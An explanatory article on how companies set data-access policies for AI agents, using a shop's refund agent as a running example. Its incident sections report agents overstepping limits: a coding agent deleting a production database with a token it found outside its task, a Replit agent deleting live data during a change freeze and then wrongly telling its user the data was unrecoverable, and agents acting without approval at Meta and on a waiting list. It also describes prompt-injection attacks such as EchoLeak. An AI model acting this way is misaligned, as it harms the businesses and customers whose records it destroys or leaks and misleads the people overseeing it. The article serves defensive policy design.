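# Data-access policies for AI agents in companies

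## What an AI agent in a company can read, and who decides

A data-access policy for AI agents sets out which of a company's records an agent may read or change, under whose authority, and for how long. An AI agent here means a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as database queries, to reach a goal. Unlike a plain chatbot, which relies on its training and what the user types, an agent fetches more material as it works. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes a system that takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes it, sometimes acts on it, and returns a response.

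AI agents now reach company data through access controls built for people and conventional software, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many deployed agents handle confidential data anyway, so companies often have to decide how much access to give them and on what terms.

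### A refund request from start to finish

An online shop, for example, might use an AI agent on its support desk. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, giving her name, postcode and order number. To answer her, the agent has to read the order, her customer record and her past support tickets.

The set-up is adapted from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents serving simulated customers. Its retail part has three databases (users, products and orders) and six tools for reading them, including one that finds a customer by name and postcode and one that fetches an order. The set-up adds tickets, because real support desks keep them and they turn out to matter.

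The customer's message first enters the agent's context window, the text the model has available at each step. The model cannot open a database itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request such as "find the customer with this name and postcode". The tool, an ordinary program, then carries out the request.

To get into the database, the agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token. A support worker may have lent it her own login, or it may use a service account, which a company sets up for software instead of a person. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn against sharing logins with agents, because nobody can tell afterwards who did what. They also warn against fixed service keys, because such a key usually gives access to an entire service and works for anyone who obtains it. They prefer to give each agent its own identity,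 meaning an account or credential that only that agent uses, so that the company can limit, log and revoke its access separately.

The database then checks the account's permissions, without any information about the customer, the kettle or the reason for the query. If the account may read the whole orders table, the database will return any order in it, including another customer's.

An agent's lookup often returns more data than the task needs. *LifeMem* (2026) reproduces a τ-bench conversation in which a customer returns a kettle and a wall clock. The agent looks him up by name and postcode, fetches the order, and files the return. The order lookup also brings his street address, including the suite number, into the context window, although the call that files the return contains only the order number, two item numbers and a payment reference.

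Tickets are worse in this respect because they are free text. A customer may have mentioned an illness, pasted in a card number, or named the neighbour who takes in her parcels, and no one can tell from the field's name whether it contains such details. If the model runs on an outside supplier's computers, the text leaves the company when the agent reads it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, treat that transfer as a disclosure that needs its own permission, separate from permission to read the document.

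The agent's last step is to reply to the customer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, explains why filtering this reply is no longer enough to protect privacy, although it could be for a chatbot. Sensitive data also passes through the queries an agent writes, the rows it gets back, the details it hands to other tools, and any memory it keeps between sessions. That memory can bring one customer's details into another's conversation.

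So far the agent has only read data. Issuing the refund is a write, because it changes a record and moves money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* also distinguishes data tools, which retrieve information, from action tools, which update records or send messages. Companies tend to worry more about writes, since a wrong refund shows up in the accounts while a needless look at an address leaves no visible damage. The τ-bench instructions, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, are also stricter about writes. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. For reading, it must establish who the customer is and refuse requests that concern anyone else.

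Those are instructions to a model, however. The order lookup in the kettle conversation contains only an order number. Whether a customer could look up a stranger's order depends on what the tool or the database checks. If neither checks anything, it depends on whether the model follows its instructions.

### Live systems and copies

The same agent can be harmless or dangerous depending on which copy of a company's system it is connected to. Most companies run several copies. Developers try out changes in a test environment, usually with invented records. A staging environment closely imitates the live system and is used for a final check before release. Production is the live system that customers use, and production data are the live records the business runs on.

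The labels describe the systems, but only loosely describe the data in them. If someone filled the staging database with last month's orders to make testing realistic, an agent in staging reads real addresses. To avoid this, a company needs a sanitised dataset, which is a copy or substitute with the sensitive content removed, masked or replaced. The six agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, before production. A sandbox limits what an agent can break, but it protects customers' privacy only if the records inside are safe to read.

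### The access rules that companies already have

Access control means deciding who may see or do what in a system. In role-based access control, permissions attach to a role, so anyone with the role "support worker" may open orders, customer records and tickets. Attribute-based access control adds conditions about the requester and the record. For example, the shop could let a support worker open an order only if the customer who placed it has an open ticket. Lahjouji and Colaco describe purpose-based access control, in which the system compares the reason for the access with the reason the company collected the data. The refund agent could then read the customer's order history to judge her claim, but a marketing agent could not read the same history to sell her other products.

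All of these rest on the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent, like any other user of a system, only the access its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle, at the level of single tasks, to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. It explains that companies settled for granting access by role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every new task. A support worker therefore has standing access to every order in the shop, and the company relies on her to open only the ones she needs.

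For agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) breaks the principle down into five levels, and each has a counterpart in the refund case:

- which tools the agent can see at all (it has no use for the payroll system);
- whether the current step needs the tool (there is no call for the refund tool while the agent is still identifying the customer);
- what the call may contain (this customer's order number and no other);
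- how much comes back (the order without the street address);
- what a second agent may do if the first passes it part of the work.

A company that restricts only which tools its agent can use can limit it to three tools and still expose the data of every customer it has ever had.

The terms "grant" and "approval" also need defining because people use them loosely. A grant is the authority given to an agent for a task, including which resources and operations it covers, under what conditions, and until when. An approval, in Zhou and Zhang's usage, is narrower. It is a person's explicit confirmation that allows one sensitive operation or widens the grant. A supervisor who clicks "yes" to a large refund has given an approval, but she has not let the agent read anything new.

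### How an agent differs from a program and from an employee

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows where the rules for ordinary software fail for agents. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and a reviewer can check that list against the code. An agent has no such fixed code to inspect. The paper gives the example of a browser agent told to comment on a numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, which no one could have listed before the user made the second request.

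The refund agent has the same problem within a single request. If an old ticket mentions that the shop has already replaced this kettle once, it is sensible for the agent to open the earlier order next, but no one planned for it to need that order. A grant that covers only the order in the customer's message would prevent the agent from opening the earlier one, while a grant that covers all orders would let it read far too much.

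The *Empirical Evaluation* paper argues that software can work out an agent's permissions at the moment someone assigns a task, because the task arrives as machine-readable text. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that the text is enough, since people leave so much out when they describe a task. The refund case suggests that both have a point. "Refund this order" makes clear that the agent doesn't need payroll data, but not whether it may read last year's order. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions no one can fully predict, and the NCCoE page for the same NIST project, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

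Treating the agent as a new colleague fails for other reasons. Fisher and Galluzzo stress that an agent can work through far more records than any person, and far faster, and that it may try several routes to its goal, some through data or tools that no one expected it to use. A support worker with access to every order will in practice open a tiny fraction of them, so her slowness has always helped protect the data, though no policy mentions it.

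She also notices when something is odd. If a search brought up another customer's medical complaint, she would probably close it, and she would hesitate before changing a stranger's booking. An agent may or may not do the same. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. We can't tell much from one incident about how often agents overstep, especially since this one involved changing data rather than reading it. But there is some broader evidence that models are poor judges of who may see what. Lahjouji and Colaco cite tests in which even strong models handled conflicting permissions and role-based access badly.

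Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that ordinary software lacks in this form. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For instance, a line in a support ticket might tell the agent to include other customers' addresses in its reply. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* mentions a reported case in which text in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

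### Who takes part, and what they have to settle

Four parties usually have a stake in the decision. The data owner is the manager responsible for a set of records; in the shop, that might be the head of customer service for tickets and someone in finance for payments. Security staff look at how the agent logs in and what an attacker could reach through it. Privacy or legal staff check whether the law and the company's promises to its customers allow this use. Much of their work is applying data minimisation and purpose limitation, the rules that a company should collect, keep and disclose no more than a stated purpose requires. The team that wants the agent knows the task best, and its work suffers if the access is too narrow.

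That team should not decide alone, because it has an incentive to ask for too much access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that the value of agents lies in their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. The six agencies describe a fictional company that gives a purchasing agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who later gets in through a minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The agencies want companies to name who owns such risks. They also want the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, to decide when a human must approve an action.

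A company partly depends on its suppliers to limit what an agent can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work among developers, who build agents whose permissions can be adjusted to the task; the company that deploys the agent, which sets the limits for its own setting; and cloud platforms, which provide the closed-off environments that enforce those limits. A shop that buys a ready-made support agent should therefore find out early whether the product can restrict the agent to one customer's records, because a policy requiring that limit will have little effect if the product can't enforce it.

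The policy itself has to answer six questions. For the refund agent, the answers might look like this:

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which data? | The order in the request, earlier orders for the same item, the customer's record without her street address, and her tickets from the past year |
| Which operations? | Reading all of these; proposing a refund, which a support worker approves |
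| For whom? | The customer whose identity the agent has established in this conversation |
| For what purpose? | Settling this refund, and not marketing or the training of models |
| For how long? | Until the ticket closes |
| On what evidence? | A trial on sanitised records, with logs of everything the agent opened |

Out-of-scope access is anything the agent reads or changes beyond its grant or beyond what the refund requires. The grant covers a year of tickets, but reading all of them to settle a claim about one kettle would still be out of scope, because the refund doesn't require it.

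Existing guidance covers these questions unevenly. The agencies ask companies to limit access to the "exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", which addresses three of them, and privacy law covers purpose at length. The guidance is weakest on evidence. The agencies recommend widening an agent's access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when, but they do not say how good the results must be, or how many cases a company should have seen, before the agent gets more access.

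## Finding what an agent can reach and what could go wrong

A company can't decide which data an agent may use until it knows which data the agent can already open. In *What to do first when you get 90 days*, a Help Net Security interview about agents that are already at work, Kelly Herrell, chief executive of the security firm Nol8, wants to see the data path: what the agent can reach, what can enter its context window, which tools, models and other agents it can call, and where the results can go. He asks for this instead of the more obvious starting point, a list of the company's agents and the systems each one connects to.

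Herrell sells Nol8, which filters data as it moves along this path, and his advice to put off building masked copies or redesigning agents' identities suits that product. But his questions are useful without Nol8, and a small company could answer them in a spreadsheet.

### Tracing the data path

The refund agent is meant to connect to users, products, orders and tickets. To find out what it can actually open, a reviewer should search everything the agent's account can read on the machine where it runs, such as settings files, saved logins and old scripts, and collect every password, key and token. The reviewer should then check what each credential opens with the service that issued it, because the credential's name and its creator's memory are unreliable guides.

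Labels can make live data look like test data, or the reverse, as Replit's help pages show. Replit runs a platform where people build apps by telling an agent what they want. The workspace and the published app both use a setting called DATABASE_URL, but it leads to test data in the workspace and live data in the published app. Another workspace setting can read "production" even though the workspace uses the development database. When Replit moved its development databases to new infrastructure, it saved the old connection details among each app's secrets. Until June 2026, copying an older app could also produce one that shared the original's database.

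Replit therefore tells customers to compare the actual addresses, and to look in the database for something they recently created in the live app. Any company can use the second check. If this morning's real orders appear in the supposed test database, it holds live data.

An agent's credentials can also give it access to more credentials. Herrell says the data store that surprises companies most is the ticketing system, where a single ticket may contain a customer's account details and a pasted log with a working credential. Suppose a developer at the shop once pasted the warehouse system's password into a ticket. An agent allowed to read tickets can now read that password, though nobody meant to give it access to the warehouse system.

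The tracing therefore has to go in rounds. Someone lists what the agent's credentials open, searches those stores for further credentials, adds whatever those open, and stops when a round turns up nothing new. The risk from a stray password depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent that can run any command on its machine could use the password to log in to the warehouse, while a refund agent with only a few fixed lookups could not, although it could still repeat the password in a reply.

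Herrell also lists customer-relationship systems, shared drives, knowledge bases and chat history as overlooked data stores. Backups, log files and the agent's own memory belong on the list too, since they hold copies of the same data.

To find out what enters the context window, a company needs to look at what the tools return. The order lookup in the kettle case returned a street address that nobody had asked for, and only a record of the response would reveal that. Herrell says that when he asks companies for every such interaction, they can almost always show him only a sample. A sample is enough to find the address, which comes back with every order, but it is much less useful for finding rare items. If one ticket in ten thousand contains a card number, someone who checks a hundred tickets has about a 1% chance of finding one.

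The company should also identify who receives the data. The model's supplier receives whatever enters the context window. It may also go to a search service, a second agent, or a monitoring tool that stores conversations so that engineers can look for faults. The company should find out what each of these recipients keeps and for how long. The agent's results go to the customer, to colleagues who act on them, and into ticket notes, memory and logs.

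Herrell would spend the first week mapping the paths and measuring what sensitive data crosses them, and would postpone trying to classify every record perfectly. That seems reasonable for a first pass if the company treats each data store as sensitive until someone has looked inside.

### Grading each store by four harms

Once the company has listed the data stores, it needs to know which ones to worry about. The most familiar harm is disclosure, where a stranger, a supplier or a colleague sees data they should not. An agent can also corrupt or delete records.

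The risk of combining records is easier to overlook, because each record can be harmless on its own. Suppose a customer asks the shop in a ticket to hold her parcel until the 14th because the family is away. Her customer record contains her address, and her order history includes an expensive camera. Together, these three facts could be useful to a burglar. Herrell points out that the effort of gathering such facts from several systems used to protect them, as the support worker's slowness did. An agent may collect all three while settling an ordinary refund.

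The fourth harm comes from copies that the company cannot recall. Once the agent has sent a ticket to an outside model, saved part of it in memory or quoted it in an email, deleting the ticket does not delete those copies.

For the shop, a first set of grades might look like this:

| Store | Disclosure | Corruption or deletion | Combination | Copies beyond recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue | Low: it is public | Medium: customers may see wrong prices | Low | Low |
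| Orders | Medium | High: deliveries and refunds depend on them | High: they reveal what is in which house | Medium |
| Customer records | High | High | High: they link a name to everything else | High |
| Tickets | High: they may contain illnesses, card numbers or passwords | Medium | High | High: the whole text may go to the model's supplier |
| Backups | High: they hold the same data as the live records | High: the shop may have nothing left to restore | High | Medium |

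A stray credential gets the same grades as whatever it gives access to. The grades in the table assume that the agent can both read and write, so a read-only credential removes most of the danger in the second column but does not change the other columns. The combination grade also depends on what else the agent can access, so connecting another store that looks harmless can make the existing ones more dangerous.

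Adding the four grades into a single score would be a mistake, because the remedies differ. A good backup can restore deleted data, for example, but it can't help a customer whose address a stranger has already read.

### Two deleted databases

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted while the incident was still going on.

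The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he had no idea it could do anything more, but it also allowed the agent to delete production volumes. In nine seconds, a single command, with no request for confirmation, deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

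The next morning, people came to collect their rental cars, but the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them. The deletion had thus led to a corruption problem, because the two systems held different customer lists.

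Reports differ on the date and on how much PocketOS lost. Crane's post dates the deletion to the Friday, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates it a day later. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, which appears to be out of date. Railway and Crane both told Leib that Railway had restored the data, within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a longer disruption, in which PocketOS had to work from the old backup for two days.

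Other companies shouldn't count on the same luck. Railway recovered the data from off-site copies it keeps for disasters. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for the same help after a command inside a database had wiped its contents. The customer was told that this case was very different because the safeguard had been for a deleted volume.

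The most important disagreement for access policy is over whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. If he is right, a token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But the token was for managing domains, and if those belonged to the live service, it would have needed access to production. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works but doesn't mention any on what it can do there, so even a narrower token with access to production might have been able to delete the volume.

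A safer rule would have been to keep any credential that can access production out of every file a staging agent can read. Railway has since begun delaying deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website, so the customer has time to undo them whatever token the agent has found.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and it listed rules it said it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, though several news reports quoted it as a confession. A language model asked for its reasons writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, and that answer may not match what led to the earlier command. The reply also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool programmers use to keep versions of their code, but deleting a disk at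 a hosting company is not a git command. The command itself, the token's permissions and where the token was stored are much better evidence, and Crane and Railway largely agree on them.

An earlier case at Replit shows that an agent can be wrong about whether its own actions can be undone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had already declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he restored it himself.

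Replit used one database for both development and the live app, a possibility SaaStr admits it had never considered. This agent therefore already had access to the live records while it experimented, and didn't have to search for a credential. Separate databases, with a credential for the development one only, would have prevented the deletion without any warnings.

Replit soon introduced that separation. Its agent can no longer modify the production database directly, but for most apps it can still read a continually updated copy. This guards against deletion but doesn't reduce the risk of disclosure. The agent can also still change live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, Replit removes the same column from production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user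 reading the warning.

PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings and SaaStr had its eleven warnings. Neither helped, because in both cases the agent had a credential that worked on the live database. Instructions may well make such mistakes rarer, but a written ban on accessing production data doesn't stop an agent that breaks it and can reach a working credential.

### Two exposures without a stray credential

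Tighter credentials would not have prevented every incident. In March 2026 The Information reported that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the incorrect advice, which exposed sensitive company and user data for almost two hours to engineers who had no permission to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

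Some later versions misreport what the agent did. For example, SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* claims that the agent bypassed the company's access management. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* said that the agent only answered a question and that the engineer should have made other checks. Meta has an interest in blaming the engineer, but the original report also describes only a forum post by the agent. Meta also said that the data never left the company, according to Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (2026).

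Narrower limits on what the agent could read would probably have changed nothing, since an agent can give advice that puts data at risk without having access to that data. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have helped if the engineer had spotted the mistake. Requiring a second person to approve any change that gave more staff access to user data would have been more reliable, and would also have caught the same bad advice from a human colleague. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee said other security problems contributed, so this check may not have been the only safeguard missing.

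The inventory therefore needs to trace the agent's output to the people who use it. At the shop, a support worker might ask the refund agent how to give a courier access to delivery addresses, and then follow its instructions. The agent's own permissions would not limit what the worker did.

Researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and office documents. An outsider could send someone an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions that Copilot might follow, which is a form of prompt injection. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Copilot would read the message, look up sensitive internal material and send it to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. As far as anyone knows, no attacker has used the flaw.

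Copilot's permission system is meant to let users reach only their own files. The attack didn't need to break that rule, because it used the victim's legitimate access. Listing only what Copilot could open would not have revealed the problem. The weakness is one step later on the data path, where strangers' emails enter the same context window as confidential documents. The refund agent has the same weakness, since it reads text from customers in every case.

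TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. An access rule based on this could forbid an agent to open confidential files while it is working with text from an outsider, or bar it from sending anything out once it has opened them. Either rule would have stopped EchoLeak but would also make the agent less useful, because people often want it to read a customer's email and the contract together.

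Companies using Copilot could not have fixed the flaw themselves. Aim reported it in January 2025, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and the public learned of it only in June. During those five months, customers could still limit how much Copilot could reach, even without knowing of any particular flaw.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists no known exploitation, and Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers said that Copilot would also hide the source of the instructions, so a victim might have seen few signs of an attack.

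The record lists the danger to confidentiality as high and the danger to availability as none, so the flaw could leak data but not take it out of service. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US national vulnerability database scored it 7.5. Specialists can differ this much over one flaw, so a company should write down its reasons for grading a store "medium". The scoring system has no separate heading for harmful combinations or for copies that nobody can get back, so a company that borrows it will have to add those.

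### What incident reports cannot show

All four cases show that a certain kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many agents had a production token within reach that April and didn't use it. Surveys don't fill this gap. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that 39% of respondents to a SailPoint survey said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the agents performed.

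Most of the details come from people with something at stake. Crane was angry at his suppliers and wanted them to change. Railway recommends its own safer products in its reply, and Aim sells protection for AI agents. Their accounts may still be true, but the most trustworthy parts are those that opponents agree on, such as the stray token at PocketOS.

Published incidents also probably give too much weight to deletion and too little to disclosure. A company notices a deleted database within minutes, and the deletion makes a good story, especially if the agent admits to it afterwards. An agent that reads ten thousand customer records it didn't need causes no outage, so the company may never find out. Cases in which a control worked are also missing, because companies have little reason to announce them.

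Incident databases have these problems and some of their own. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, an entry on the Meta case, is based on a single news article and presents its claims as allegations. Counting such entries to estimate risk largely measures news coverage.

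Even a single case like PocketOS gives a company something to test. The company can take every credential it has found within an agent's reach and try a harmless request with it, such as listing the names of the production volumes. If the request succeeds, the agent could get at least that far too. If every request fails, the result covers only the credentials the company found. To learn how often its agents go out of scope, the company would have to log every task and every refused request, even when nothing goes wrong.

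## Choosing between no access, sanitised copies and live records

Once a company knows what its agent could reach, it has to decide what the agent may use on its first day. Most companies start from one of five policies. For the refund agent, they would work like this:

| Starting policy | What the refund agent can do | The worst that could happen |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Explain the returns policy while a support worker looks up the order | Wrong advice |
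| Sanitised copies only | Practise on altered or invented orders, but not settle a real claim | Exposure of any real details that the sanitising missed |
| Read-only live access | Check the real order and recommend a refund | Disclosure of every record it can open |
| Live access that mirrors the user's rights | See, and perhaps change, whatever the person it works for can | Disclosure of or damage to everything within that person's reach |
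| Live access with writing | Check the order and pay the refund | Wrong payments and altered or deleted records, as well as disclosure |

A company can choose a different policy for each data store. Protecting the tickets gives the shop no reason to hide its public product catalogue from the agent.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed picture of what companies choose. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and collected 306 survey responses from practitioners. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

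### What speaks for and against each policy

An agent with no access to company records can't leak them. This policy suits tasks that need no records, such as explaining how to return a parcel. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise companies to ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value step may be a safer way to save time. For example, if a shop refunded every cracked item under £30, nobody would have to read old support tickets about cracked kettles. For other claims, a support worker would have to look up the order herself, and she might well paste the customer's details into the chat to save time. The agent would then have whatever customer data she chose to share.

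Sanitised copies let developers watch the agent work before any customer depends on it. Three of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use sandboxes or simulated environments. One team's agent, which moves old code to a newer version, makes and tests its changes in a mirrored copy of the system. The team merges the changes only after software has verified them. This works well for code because a change that passes its tests in a faithful copy will usually work in the original. But an agent confined to a copy can't settle a claim from a customer who wrote to the shop this morning, because the copy has no record of her.

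Read-only live access lets an agent read current records without changing them. Six of the interviewed teams use it, more than any other security measure the interviewees described. In one case, an agent investigates faults in a live computer system, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out. The agent can't delete or corrupt records itself, and a person sees its proposal before anything changes. It can still disclose data, combine harmless records into something dangerous, and leave copies in places the company doesn't control. The protection also depends on the account the agent's tools use. A tool named "look up order" may log in with an account that can write, so the database itself has to block changes.

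One team narrows access further with wrapper interfaces, which are tools the company builds between the agent and the production system. The shop could give its agent a tool that returns the item, price and delivery date but not the street address.

Under a policy of mirrored rights, the agent can open only what the person it is working for could open. This guards against the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions uses an agent with more permissions to do what they couldn't do themselves. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.

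How well mirroring protects the data depends on whose rights the agent mirrors. If the refund agent acts for the customer, it can open only her orders, but if it acts for the support worker, it can open every order in the shop. The risk is greater if the agent operates a browser the way a person does. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that such an agent doesn't depend on specially defined tools and can take any action a human can take with a computer. In the worker's logged-in browser, that would include changing records.

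Only one of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed mirrors its users' permissions. It said this remains difficult because the agent can bypass the settings when tools or documents have conflicting permissions. For example, a support worker might be unable to open the fraud team's folder but able to use the shop's search tool, which has indexed a report from that folder. Unless someone has decided which permission takes precedence, the agent may well find the report.

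Write access lets the agent finish the job, so a customer who complains at midnight can get her refund within minutes. But it also lets the agent make changes nobody intended. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group.

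An agent's write access can be narrow. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, mentions agents that may buy things up to a set amount and must ask permission to spend more. A refund tool could have a similar limit and accept only orders placed by the customer the agent is talking to.

The five policies therefore can't be ranked neatly from safe to dangerous. An agent that can only add the label "arrived damaged" to one ticket has write access, but it could do far less harm than a read-only agent that can open the whole customer table. The IMDA, Singapore's regulator for the digital economy, distinguishes between which systems an agent can reach and what it can do in them. A company also needs to decide how many records the agent can open in each system.

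### What the law requires

Three sets of rules often shape the choice. All three limit which data a company can give its agents, but none bans agents from live records.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its close UK equivalent cover information about identifiable people. Under purpose limitation, a company must state why it collects such information and may not use it for something incompatible with that purpose. Under data minimisation, the information must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.

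The ICO applies both principles to agents. It warns companies against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do, and against giving an agent information just because it might be useful one day. The shop could decide what the agent needs from a purpose such as "settling refund claims", but hardly from "improving customer service". The ICO also expects companies to check whether an agent could infer something sensitive that no field contains, such as an illness from a series of tickets. *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that the ICO published these views in January 2026 and that they are not formal guidance.

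Data minimisation has different consequences for running the agent and for testing it. The agent needs the real order to settle a claim, but invented orders may be enough to test whether it can read one correctly. If they are, the shop would struggle to argue that real ones are necessary. Real orders copied into a staging database are still personal data, and the law still applies to them, unless the company has altered them so thoroughly that they no longer relate to anyone identifiable. This is more difficult than it may seem.

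In the United States, the HIPAA health-privacy rules require hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for a task. The limit doesn't apply when a doctor or hospital requests a patient's information to treat them, so an agent that gathers records for a doctor may be allowed to see more than one that prepares bills. HIPAA also requires organisations to identify which groups of staff need which kinds of information. That requirement was written with people in mind, so a hospital that uses an agent has to decide where the agent fits. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 43% of respondents named HIPAA as one of the frameworks that most influence how they govern agents, ahead of NIST's AI risk framework at 37%.

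The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, binds companies mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks. Of the three, it has the most specific rules about copies. A company may not use live card numbers in a test or staging system unless it protects that system as strictly as the systems that handle real payments. Most companies would find it impractical to copy the payments table into staging under that rule. The standard also applies to any system that stores, processes or transmits card numbers, so a card number pasted into a ticket could bring the refund agent under it, and perhaps the model's supplier too.

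### What the authorities advise

The cyber-security agencies are stricter than the law. Read literally, their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out the refund agent, because customers mention illnesses in their tickets. But the agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access in phases, which would make little sense if the agent could never handle sensitive data.

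In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent looks up customers' accounts. A company connects it to an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's permissions, and an attacker takes the component over. Because the agent relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, the attacker can use it to manage accounts, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies blame the stored permissions and the weak separation between agents, and they recommend checking permission afresh for each request. This advice helps a company that has already decided to let an agent read accounts.

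The IMDA asks companies to consider the range of an agent's actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much the agent decides for itself, rather than confining agents to low-risk tasks in this way. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a summary for companies entering that market, highlights the IMDA's advice to apply least privilege to tools and limit write access to databases.

A shop in Britain could let its agent read one customer's order in line with the ICO's guidance and still go against the agencies' advice. That advice isn't binding on the shop, but after a leak the shop would have to explain why it didn't follow it.

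### The case for barring agents from production data

A ban limits the damage even if a company doesn't know how often its agent fails, because an agent with no route to the records can't leak them. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 requests a year with access to all 200,000 customer records. If one request in a million leaked the whole customer table, the shop would have nearly a 10% chance of such a leak each year, and it would need millions of trial runs to notice a failure that rare.

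The shop can also limit the damage without banning all access to live data. If the database gives the agent only the records of the customer in the current conversation, the same failure exposes one person instead of 200,000. A complete ban is still easier to verify, because the shop only has to confirm that nothing within the agent's reach opens live data. With a limit of one customer per conversation, it has to confirm that every tool and query applies the limit correctly, including any tools added later.

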